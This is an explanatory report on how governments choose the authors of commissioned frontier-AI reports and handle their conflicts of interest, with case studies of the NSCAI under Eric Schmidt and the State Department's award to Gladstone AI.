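# Who writes government-commissioned reports on frontier AI: author selection, independence and conflicts of interest

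## How governments choose report authors, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Governments often ask people outside their staff to report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US Congress created a commission on the wider subject of AI and national security in 2018. Since then, the State Department has hired a small firm, the governor of California has invited a group of scholars, the European Union has advertised for volunteers, and groups of countries have nominated scientists to international panels. In October 2026, a White House task force requested a report on AI risk. Here, a commissioned report means one that a government asks outsiders to write, whether or not anyone pays them.

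Most legislators and journalists cannot check the technical claims in a government-commissioned report on frontier AI, so they tend to ask who wrote it. Critics have accused various authors of serving the AI industry, investors, or existential-risk advocates, meaning people and funders who prioritize preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. How seriously to take such an accusation depends partly on how the government chose the author.

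### Five routes to authorship

Congress can set the rules for a commission's membership by statute, as it did for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The statute, quoted in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), made the fifteen members federal employees "appointed for the life of the Commission". They had to give the President and Congress three public reports, with an optional classified annex, as the court noted in an earlier ruling, *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Nat'l Sec. Comm'n on Artificial Intelligence*. Members of Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners. For that reason Trump (2018), in his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, declined to treat the commission as part of the executive branch, where the statute had put it.

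When a department contracts out a report instead, it describes the work it wants and hires a firm, which picks the writers. Officials usually comment on drafts and decide whether to accept the final report, and US agencies normally keep the right to end a contract early. The department may also hand the choice of authors to a body with its own appointment rules. In one such case, Congress requested a report on drug pricing from the National Academies, the US science academies that advise the government, and the Academies appointed the committee. The report cost taxpayers $1.2 million, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group.

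A governor or minister can also invite people directly, which is the quickest route and has the fewest rules. No statute fixes the number of authors, their term or what they must declare. The experts' own employers often pay for their time. The governor's staff have no formal right to edit the report, but no rule stops them from asking for changes.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply as unpaid chairs of the working groups for the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary rulebook for showing compliance with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models. The office, a unit of the European Commission, selected chairs for their expertise, independence and ability to run the process. The chairs wrote the text, and the office oversaw the drafting. The office and the AI Board, which represents the member states,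 would then judge whether the text was adequate. If it was not, the Commission could write common rules itself. The call contained no procedure for removing a chair. The European Commission (2025) used the same process that autumn for a second code, on transparent generative AI systems.

States usually nominate the members of international panels, and a host government or an international organisation appoints them. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments nominate authors, a bureau of scientists selects from the nominees, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Panels on AI need not copy the line-by-line approval, which greatly affects who controls the text.

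| Route | Who picks | Who pays | Who can edit | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats created by statute | Office-holders named in the law | The public budget | The members themselves | Hard for anyone, if seats last as long as the body |
| Contract | The department picks the firm, the firm picks the writers | The department | The firm, after officials' comments | The department, by ending the contract |
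| Governor's invitation | The governor | Often the experts' employers | The authors; staff may ask informally | The governor, informally |
| Open call (EU) | The agency, among applicants | Nobody pays the chairs | The chairs, under the agency's oversight | No stated procedure |
| State nomination, then appointment | States propose, a host or international body appoints | The host or the organisation | The authors; states may comment or approve | The appointing body, under its own rules |

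Whether a government pays a report's authors does not reliably show how much it controls them. A commissioner on the federal payroll can ignore the people who appointed her if her seat lasts for the life of the commission. An unpaid chair has less freedom if the agency must approve her text, and she also needs a salary from somewhere else.

### Interests, affiliations, opinions and appearances

The usual starting point is the definition in the public service guidelines of the OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly high-income countries. Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists when a public official has private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". The definition also works for outside experts if one replaces "official duties" with "public task". The word "could" means that a person has a conflict even if she never acts improperly.

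The most obvious private interests are financial, such as shares, patents, fees or a spouse's job. An institutional affiliation is a tie to an organisation that cares about the result, such as a university department with a corporate sponsor or an unpaid seat on a charity's board. The OECD also counts affiliations as private interests, including those with non-profit bodies, if they could reasonably be thought likely to influence the work. An intellectual commitment is a strong position that someone has already taken in public. It can bias judgement even when no money is involved, because people are often reluctant to admit they were wrong.

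The OECD defines an apparent conflict as one where an interest looks as if it could influence the work but in fact could not. An expert who sold her shares last year, but whose old company biography still lists them, has an apparent conflict. The OECD also recognises a potential conflict, which would become a real one if the person later took on a particular task. Critics and defenders of a report often argue about different things, with one side describing how an interest looks and the other whether it could actually influence the work.

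The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) sets rules for choosing committee members. A financial interest disqualifies a candidate if the committee's work could affect it "directly and predictably". A current job, paid advisory role or board seat with an organisation that has such an interest also disqualifies them. Holdings under $15,000 and diversified funds do not count, though income of any size does. The Academies can make an exception if no available candidate without a conflict has the necessary expertise, but they must disclose the exception publicly.

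Past ties from the last five years and published positions on a question central to the study require only disclosure. Strong opinions do not disqualify people who are open to changing their minds, although the Academies may add members with contrasting views. POGO complained in December 2021, three months after the policy took effect, that it still let people with problematic interests onto committees.

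### Independent of whom?

Independence means freedom from direction or pressure, so calling an author independent is not very informative unless the reader knows whom they are independent of. An author can be independent of the government that commissioned the report, of industry, or of funders and advocates, and can easily be independent of one but not the others.

For example, members of the 2018 commission had secure seats, which gave them considerable independence from the government. But the draft biographies that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) released after a freedom-of-information request list senior people from Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. By contrast, a scientist at a government laboratory may have no stake in any AI company but work for the body that commissioned the report. The Academies let an employee of a sponsoring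 body serve if she brings unique expertise, has no part in the sponsor's policy-making on the subject, and would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. Working scientists often meet these conditions, but senior officials in policy roles do not.

A researcher at a non-profit institute may have no ties to government or industry and still rely on one foundation for her salary. If that foundation campaigns for a particular law, she may risk her salary by opposing it, even though she is independent of industry.

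Capture means that a group has steered public advice as a whole towards its own aims, either because it supplies the advice or because it stands to gain from it. The familiar example, which the OECD lists among its concerns, is a regulator that grows too close to the companies it supervises. Advocates can in principle capture a panel too. Capture can occur even when no author has a conflict of interest. For example, a government could appoint ten people who declare no conflicts but all trained in the same two laboratories and share the same assumptions. A panel whose authors have conflicts is not necessarily captured, because their interests may oppose each other.

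### One professor under several rules

Suppose a government wants a computer science professor to join a panel that will advise on whether to make safety testing of AI models compulsory. She owns $40,000 of shares in a start-up that sells such tests. Her laboratory receives funding from a foundation that has publicly called for licensing AI models. Two years ago she published essays warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

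A rule that covers only financial holdings would apply to her shares but not to her grant or her essays. She could sell the shares the day before joining the panel and have nothing to declare. Yet the shares are arguably the weakest of the three influences on her, since the grant pays her staff and she is known for the essays.

Under the Academies' policy, the shares would disqualify her because compulsory testing would directly help a company that sells tests. They would not disqualify her if they were worth $12,000, but someone would have to value stock in an unlisted start-up. The foundation has taken a public position, so she would normally have to disclose its grant, but research support that a funder awards on merit and without restrictions is exempt. The Academies could still require disclosure under a catch-all clause if they judged that the grant would affect public trust in the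 committee. She would have to list the essays because they are less than five years old, and the Academies might appoint a sceptic alongside her.

The EU's open call set a broader test and left more to discretion. Chairs could have no financial "or other interest" that might affect their independence, and applicants had to declare direct and indirect interests. The shares would probably rule her out whatever their value, because the call set no minimum. The grant could count as an "other interest". It is unclear whether the essays would, because an opinion is not obviously an interest, and applicants had to submit a CV but not a list of positions they had taken. The public might never learn how the office decided, because it said only that appointed chairs' declarations "might" be published.

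Two other kinds of rule apply to the committee as a whole. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires many US advisory bodies to have balanced membership and open proceedings. Since 1997, Congress has required the Academies' panels both to avoid direct conflicts and to seek balance among points of view, as the consumer group CSPI explained in a critical study of the panels. Under a balance rule, the professor's essays would be a reason to look for someone who disagrees with her, but the rule alone would not address her shares.

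In contracting, governments usually check for an organisational conflict of interest, meaning that a firm's other business could bias its work for the government. If a consultancy hired the professor to write its report, the government would check the consultancy's other clients but could miss her grant and essays.

A rule that excluded everyone with a published view on AI risk would exclude most of the people who have thought about it, and the OECD warns that overly strict controls may deter people from serving. An expert who has written nothing on the subject may also have equally firm opinions that nobody can look up.

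### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Governments have a much smaller pool of independent experts to choose from on frontier AI than on a subject like bridge building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and one to academia. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. These counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that selects notable models by hand, so they are not a census. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier", but the university share is unlikely to be higher among frontier models, which cost the most to train.

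Developers are also publishing less about their models. Stanford HAI found that they had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as parameter counts for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can test these models, but a government that wants to learn how a company built one mostly has to ask someone who works or used to work there.

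Industry also leads in recruiting new AI PhDs, though by a smaller margin. Of those who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to industry and 31.59% to academia, according to the education chapter of the same Stanford HAI index. Industry's share has stopped growing. These figures cover only new graduates, many of whom will never work on a frontier model. Still, enough went to academia that it is an exaggeration to say everyone who understands frontier AI works for a lab.

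The evidence for the parallel claim about funders is weaker, because grants are harder to count than models. Philanthropic foundations, most prominently Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), have paid for much of the university and non-profit work on catastrophic risk from AI. If the claim is roughly right, a government that avoids company employees when it looks for experts on extreme risks will often end up with people who share a funder. Excluding both groups would leave few candidates, and they might not be very expert.

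### Evidence of an interest and evidence of its effect

A share register can prove that an author had a financial interest, but not that the interest changed the report. When a private interest has actually compromised someone's work, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption rather than a conflict of interest. The Academies likewise stress that finding a conflict of interest is not a judgement on the person's behaviour or character.

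A recommendation that suits its author's interests is weak evidence that a conflict of interest influenced a report, though it is the most common argument for such influence. The causation can run the other way. Someone who believes that AI models need testing may found a testing company for that reason, and would have recommended tests even without a financial stake. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a call from a sponsor, a co-author who objected at the time, or a conclusion that departs from the panel's own findings in a way that favors a member's holdings. A comparison with a similar panel whose members had no such stake would also help, but this is rarely possible because governments seldom commission the same report twice.

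A lack of this stronger evidence does not show that an author was uninfluenced either. Interests can affect which topics a panel never discusses and which experts its members call, and neither leaves much of a record. This is the practical reason for rules that apply to the interest itself, even though they will sometimes exclude people whose interests would not have changed the report.

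## 2018–2021: a commission set up by Congress and chaired by an AI investor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of its annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. The commissioners were to review advances in AI and recommend how the United States could develop the technology for its national security. Congress earmarked $10 million for the work, according to AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019). It first set the commission to close in October 2020, then extended it by a year. The commissioners published their roughly 750-page final report on 1 March 2021.

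### Who filled the fifteen seats

Six Republicans and six Democrats in Congress made appointments, because the power went to the chair and the most senior minority member of each of six committees. The Defense Department filled two seats and the Commerce Department one. Inside Defense, a trade publication, pieced together the full list of members from congressional records after the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

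| Appointed by | Commissioner | Main post or background at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud |
| Defense Department | William Mark | Head of computer sciences at SRI International, a research institute |
| Commerce Department | Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist; on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin |
| Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google |
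| Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services | Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs |
| Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services |
| Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce | Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner |
| Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence | Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle |
| Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence | Steve Chien | AI group supervisor at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
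| Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition |
| Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services | Robert Work | Former deputy secretary of defense |
| John Thune (R), Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University |
| Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce | Ken Ford | Head of the Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition |
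| Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm |
| Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence | Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund |

Four commissioners worked for companies that sell AI or cloud computing: Jassy at Amazon, Catz at Oracle, Horvitz at Microsoft and Moore at Google. Schmidt had run Google, Louie advised it, and both Louie and Darby were professional investors in technology start-ups. Between four and seven of the fifteen commissioners could therefore be counted as industry members, depending on how one treats former executives and investors.

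Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud programme when their executives joined the commission. Jassy and Catz had opposite interests in who won that contract, but both companies would gain if the Pentagon bought more cloud services. Such rivalry makes it harder for one company to slant a report in its own favour, but does little to stop recommendations that suit the whole industry.

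Nobody chose the fifteen commissioners as a group, so no single official was responsible for how many worked for large technology companies. Republicans, Democrats and the Pentagon each picked at least one person who did. In the one appointment changed on ethics advice, Warner first picked Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democratic senator, but replaced him with Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve.

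### The case against Schmidt

Most of the criticism concerned Schmidt, who became chair of the commission while chairing the Defense Innovation Board, another group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Senator Elizabeth Warren collected the main allegations in a letter of 13 December 2022 to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, drawing mostly on two news investigations from that October (Warren, 2022).

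The first was by CNBC, which reported on 24 October that Schmidt had helped to write AI legislation without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. He had put his own money into one of them, Beacon, which uses AI in software for companies that ship freight. He had told the government about the stake, as Warren acknowledged, but the public learned of it only after the commission had closed.

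A week later Protocol, a technology news site, reported that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt chaired the commission.

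None of these figures shows how much Schmidt personally stood to gain from anything the commission recommended. The $2 billion includes his partners' money, and the $950 million is the most the Air Force might order. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a count of at least 57 AI investments, but this includes investments by funds in which Schmidt only had a stake.

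A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that Schmidt had followed all the rules. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal Office of Government Ethics, also told CNBC that the investments were legal but wrong. Both can be true, because the rules for part-time advisers allow much that an ethics specialist would advise against.

The government also kept Schmidt's own account of his interests secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy and open government, sued for the commission's records. EPIC (2021) found that his ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, while such forms are usually a dozen at most. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article by one of EPIC's lawyers, reports that the commission withheld all 38 pages. The length suggests that Schmidt declared many interests, as one would expect of a billionaire, but it does not show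 how many of them concerned AI.

Winters instead compiled a list from public sources. It included Rebellion Defense, the software company Abacus.AI, the data firm Civis Analytics and a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. It also included SandboxAQ, which split off from Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2022, after the commission had closed. The list gives a fair picture of Schmidt's business interests, but it is not a record of what he held while he was chair.

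### The emails about China

In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private venture, emailed the commission's director of research to ask for suggestions of people Schmidt could meet about AI, "in a personal capacity", on a trip to China that November. The director replied the same day, offering to help. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, obtained the emails through a freedom-of-information request and published them in April 2024. Wired also reported on them.

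According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, Schmidt flew out on 19 November, two weeks after the commission warned Congress about competition from China. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, whose firm invests in Chinese AI companies, and met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. He also spoke at an event with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China, whose firm a House committee later investigated over its investments in Chinese companies. That year, one of Schmidt's foundations put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with many AI holdings.

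The Tech Transparency Project argued that the request might have broken federal ethics rules, which bar officials from having subordinates spend official time on private errands. The Schmidt Futures employee did assign tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. But the government blacked out the recipients' names, so it is unclear whether commission staff or Schmidt's own employees did the work. It is also not known whom the commission's staff suggested.

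The China investments count against the claim that Schmidt used the commission to enrich himself. The commissioners wanted the United States to outcompete China in AI, and in their final report they called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing the competition the West faced. If Congress had acted on their warnings, the foundation's holding would more likely have lost value than gained it. The emails do raise a question about the private use of public staff, but that question would be the same if Schmidt had owned no shares.

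### What US law asks of a part-time adviser

Several sets of rules applied to the commissioners. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972, governs the committee as a whole. It covers groups that a statute, the President or an agency has set up or uses to get advice for the executive branch, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. These committees must announce their meetings in the Federal Register, hold them in public and make their documents available without waiting for a request, though they may withhold whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts.

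FACA's balance requirement concerns members' points of view. Their financial interests fall under other rules, which apply to each adviser individually. Most members of such committees are "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs and investments. Most of them file a confidential disclosure form with ethics officials, which is usually why the public cannot see a form like Schmidt's. At the Defense Department, as Warren noted, committee members must also sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that could affect the interests listed on the form.

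Special government employees are also subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. Its main test has four parts:

1. The adviser takes part "personally and substantially", which includes giving a recommendation.
2. She does so in a "particular matter", such as a contract, a grant, or a rule aimed at a specific group of companies.
3. She, her spouse, her business partner or her outside employer has a financial interest in that matter.
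4. The matter would affect the interest directly and predictably.

The penalty for a wilful violation can reach five years in prison. In 2022 the civil penalty was up to $110,107 for each violation.

An adviser who meets all four conditions can comply with the law by selling the holding, withdrawing from the matter, or obtaining a written waiver. For members of FACA committees, the official responsible for the appointment can grant a waiver by certifying that the government's need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request copies of these waivers. Warren asked Austin whether Schmidt or any other commissioner had received one, and whether anyone had advised Schmidt to sell Beacon or recuse himself.

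The second condition is the main reason Schmidt's investments could be legal. If the commissioners had advised the Air Force to hire Rebellion Defense, that would have been a particular matter, and Schmidt would have needed a waiver or had to stay out of it. But they had no power to award contracts, and most of their recommendations were general, such as higher spending on AI research across the government. Ethics regulations do not normally treat such broad policy as a particular matter, however much an adviser might eventually gain from it.

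So Warren's statement that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" is correct under the OECD's broad definition. That doesn't mean he broke the criminal statute, and she did not claim that he had. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022) described her bill, which would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for every advisory committee member and would subject special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal employees. Publication would have revealed Schmidt's Beacon stake while the commission was still working, but would not have required him to sell it.

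### EPIC's lawsuit

For its first year and a half, the commission met in private. It held several meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing notices, agendas or minutes. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for access to its meetings and copies of its documents. The commission's staff acknowledged the request but did nothing more, so EPIC sued two weeks later.

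Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order, but in December 2019 he ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to release records on request. Government lawyers then argued that FACA did not apply because an agency could not also be an advisory committee. They also argued that the commission was exempt because its members were permanent part-time employees.

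McFadden rejected both arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress had exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from both transparency laws in the same act, but had not exempted the AI commission. McFadden concluded that the commissioners were temporary and intermittent employees because they had day jobs, met in full session every other month and would lose their posts when the commission closed. He held that EPIC was entitled to an order requiring the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

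The commissioners held their first public meeting on 20 July 2020 (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020). They had sent Congress an interim report before then, and the final one was due eight months after the meeting. The two sides settled the remaining dispute over records in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

EPIC won on openness, and the case led to the release of thousands of pages, but not of Schmidt's disclosure form. EPIC's FACA claims were about meetings and documents, so the court never considered whether the commission's membership was balanced or whether any member had a conflict of interest.

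### Would disinterested authors have written the same report?

The commissioners' largest request was for $40 billion a year in AI research funding, the figure the report became known for. They wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in 2026, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*. They wanted the Pentagon to spend the other $8 billion a year by 2025, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

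Congress had asked for something like this, although it looks like the clearest case of commissioners helping their own industry. The commissioners explained in NSCAI's *Final Report* that the 2018 act required them to look at national competitiveness and at ways to encourage investment in research. A panel with those instructions will nearly always recommend more investment, whoever sits on it. The money would also reach Schmidt only indirectly. Universities and public laboratories do much of the research that civilian agencies pay for, so the commissioners who ran a university and a research institute had a more direct interest in that part of the request than the chair did.

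The mandate is a weaker explanation for the size of the request. Few agencies could spend thirty-two times as much within five years without wasting some of it, and a panel of budget officials would probably have proposed a slower increase. Yet the commissioners wrote that "if anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make". People who expect AI to transform warfare and the economy could sincerely believe this, as could people who own AI companies, and Schmidt belongs to both groups.

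Several other recommendations have no obvious link to anyone's investments. The commissioners proposed a White House technology council chaired by the vice president and an accredited academy to train digital specialists for the civil service (Defense One, 2021). They also proposed a way for people in national security agencies to report irresponsible uses of AI. That measure could only cause trouble for companies selling the government bad systems.

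The immigration proposals are more ambiguous. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards and to give one to every foreigner who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited US university. Technology companies would have more people to recruit, but many economists with nothing to gain favour similar policies.

The commission's proposal closest to an investors' policy is the National Technology Foundation, a federal agency that would sit beside the National Science Foundation. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of plans attached to the report, calls for the agency to accept higher risk, make "big bets" on people and ideas, and move technology from the laboratory to the market. This is roughly how venture capitalists describe their own work, and a federal agency that paid for the riskiest early stage would make their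 later investments safer. A panel without investors might well have chosen differently, for example by expanding the existing agencies.

The commissioners' interests may have had more effect on what they left out. In comments on a draft of the final report, EPIC had urged them to recommend express and binding limits on the use of AI. Winters complained that they mentioned privacy and accountability but gave Congress no specific measures to protect individuals. Companies that sell AI systems generally prefer not to face such measures. The mandate is again part of the explanation, since Congress had asked how to advance AI for defence. But it had also asked about risks and ethical concerns, as the law firm McGuireWoods noted in its summary of the report, so the commissioners could have said more. EPIC is not a neutral judge of the omission, because it campaigns for such limits.

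There is some direct evidence of Schmidt's influence on the text. On 3 August 2019 he sent the commission's executive director comments on a draft "beliefs document", in an email later published by EPIC (2021). He wrote that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because it had few regulations and a large, forgiving market for start-ups. Three months later the commissioners made competition with China central to their interim report.

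The email is evidence that Schmidt helped shape the commission's basic assumptions, as a chair normally would, but it is much weaker evidence that his shares were the reason. In a December 2021 interview, after the commission had closed, he repeated his opinion that the government should wait until something bad happened before regulating AI. This looks like a settled belief formed over a career in the technology industry, and selling all his AI shares would probably not have changed it. A co-chair with the opposite view on regulation might have changed the report more than divestment would have.

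### From recommendations to law, and to a private successor

The commissioners made their report easy to enact by attaching draft legislation and a table of the funding they wanted, both of which appear in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*. Congress had already adopted some of their interim recommendations in the defence authorisation act for 2021, according to McGuireWoods. In September 2021 the commission's official Twitter account claimed that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law, but many of those bills never passed.

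Congress provided less money than the commission recommended. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2022, compared with about $2 billion under the commissioners' doubling plan, and spending then fell far behind the plan. Warren noted that senators put $75 million into their version of the 2023 defence bill specifically to carry out the commission's recommendations. She also quoted Schmidt's boast that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", though this was his own estimate.

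The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was a larger success for ideas the commissioners had supported. It subsidised semiconductor factories and set up a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation, rather than the separate agency they had proposed. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project argued in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his proxies had played a major role in shaping the law and that companies in his network could profit from it. Both may be true, but the bill also had powerful sponsors who wanted it for their own reasons. Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced an early version of the technology directorate in 2020, before the commissioners finished their report.

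When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt continued its work privately by creating the Special Competitive Studies Project, modelled on a Cold War study group that the Rockefeller family had funded. Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, joined him, along with at least a dozen of its staff, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Henry Kissinger lent his name to the project. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which had also invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund, provided the money.

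The successor kept much of the commission's staff and its focus on China, but not its legal duties. FACA did not apply to it because it was neither set up by the government nor an official source of advice. Its staff were not federal employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute did not cover them. Journalists could no longer use the Freedom of Information Act to get its emails. But its authors also lost the official standing that had made the commission's recommendations hard for Congress to ignore.

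They have had access to policymakers, however. Schmidt testified before the House committee on competition with China in May 2023. In June 2025 the project held an exhibition in Washington's main convention centre. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that technology executives and politicians mixed there with uniformed Army officers while drones flew overhead.

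## 2022–2024: a State Department contract with Gladstone AI

The State Department paid Gladstone AI, a company of four people, $250,000 for a report on the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had earmarked 40 times as much for the NSCAI. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. Its three authors wanted Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and to create an agency that would license advanced models below that limit, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. They also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with prison as a possible penalty.

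### How a briefing firm won the award

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI start-up when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They told VentureBeat that the model convinced them AI would improve very quickly, so they left their company and spent a year studying AI safety and briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, who ran it until early 2024.

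Sources differ on when Gladstone AI was founded, probably because there are two companies. HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, dates a company in Virginia to October 2021. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* dates one incorporated in Delaware to August 2022, two months before the State Department advertised the work.

The brothers say they spent much of 2021 hearing from officials that AI risk was serious but was some other team's job. Late that year they found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed its staff. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, according to TIME.

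The bureau held a competition. HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) reproduces the details of a notice that the bureau posted on 26 October 2022. The notice offered a single award of up to $250,000 and set a deadline of 28 November. US-based non-profits, universities and for-profit companies could apply. The entry does not name the winner or give the number of applicants, but the bureau, month, sum and subject match Gladstone's award.

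The notice also explains the disagreement over dates. Jeremie Harris dates the commission to October 2022, as does the firm's description of the project, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. TIME dates it to November. The bureau advertised in October and would normally have waited for applications to close before choosing anyone, which would put the decision at the very end of November or later. VentureBeat's statement that work began in October is hard to reconcile with an open competition, unless it counts work on the bid. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, say they developed the plan over thirteen months, and counting back from delivery gives a start in late January 2023.

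Either way, the bureau advertised the work before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it was not reacting to the alarm that followed, but it may well have been reacting to Gladstone. Gladstone had told the bureau that AI was a security problem, and the bureau then paid it to assess how bad the problem was. Companies that sell advice to governments often find work this way, and it need not involve anything improper. But Gladstone had been talking to the bureau's staff for about a year, while other applicants had a month to work out what the bureau wanted.

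According to Gladstone, the State Department asked for an assessment of "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This brief explains some of the criticism of the report. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the business site TheStreet, complained that the report left out the harm AI was already doing. A nonproliferation bureau would not normally ask about existing harms such as biased hiring software, whoever wrote its report.

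### The disclaimer

The first page states that the report was produced "for review by the United States Department of State", that its authors are responsible for its contents, and that their views are not those of the department or the government. Few people who heard about the report will have read that page. TIME's headline attributed the warning of an "extinction-level" threat to a "government-commissioned report". That is accurate, but readers could easily take the warning for the government's own opinion. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the report, or about whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

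Officials did have some part in the work. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone held workshops where weapons experts from across the government looked for weaknesses in its analysis and recommendations. He did not say what they objected to or what Gladstone changed. The disclaimer therefore establishes who is responsible for the text, but not how much officials shaped it.

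### Which conflict rules applied

News reports called the award a contract, but HigherGov lists it as a cooperative agreement, which is closer to a grant. Under a 1977 law, US agencies should use a contract to buy something for the government's own use, and a grant or cooperative agreement to support work that serves a wider public purpose. They should choose a cooperative agreement over a grant if they expect to be substantially involved. In an earlier notice from the same bureau, the State Department told applicants that its staff are "more actively involved" in cooperative agreements than in grants.

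A report meant to inform a bureau's own decision looks more like a purchase, so the bureau arguably used the wrong instrument. This matters because the main US rules on organisational conflicts of interest cover only contracts. For grants and cooperative agreements, federal rules generally require agencies to have a conflict-of-interest policy and recipients to disclose potential conflicts in writing. Any such disclosure by Gladstone is not public.

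The contract rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, are still the best test available because they were written for firms like Gladstone. EU procurement law has a comparable test. Under the US rules, the official in charge of a contract must look for organisational conflicts of interest early and avoid or reduce any significant one before awarding the contract. Since a 1995 decision, the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, has sorted these conflicts into three groups.

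"Biased ground rules" means that a firm helped write the terms of a competition it then entered. Gladstone's briefings may have influenced the bureau's decision to advertise, but there is no evidence that the firm drafted the notice. Merely persuading an agency that it has a problem does not normally count, since that would bar most consultants from bidding.

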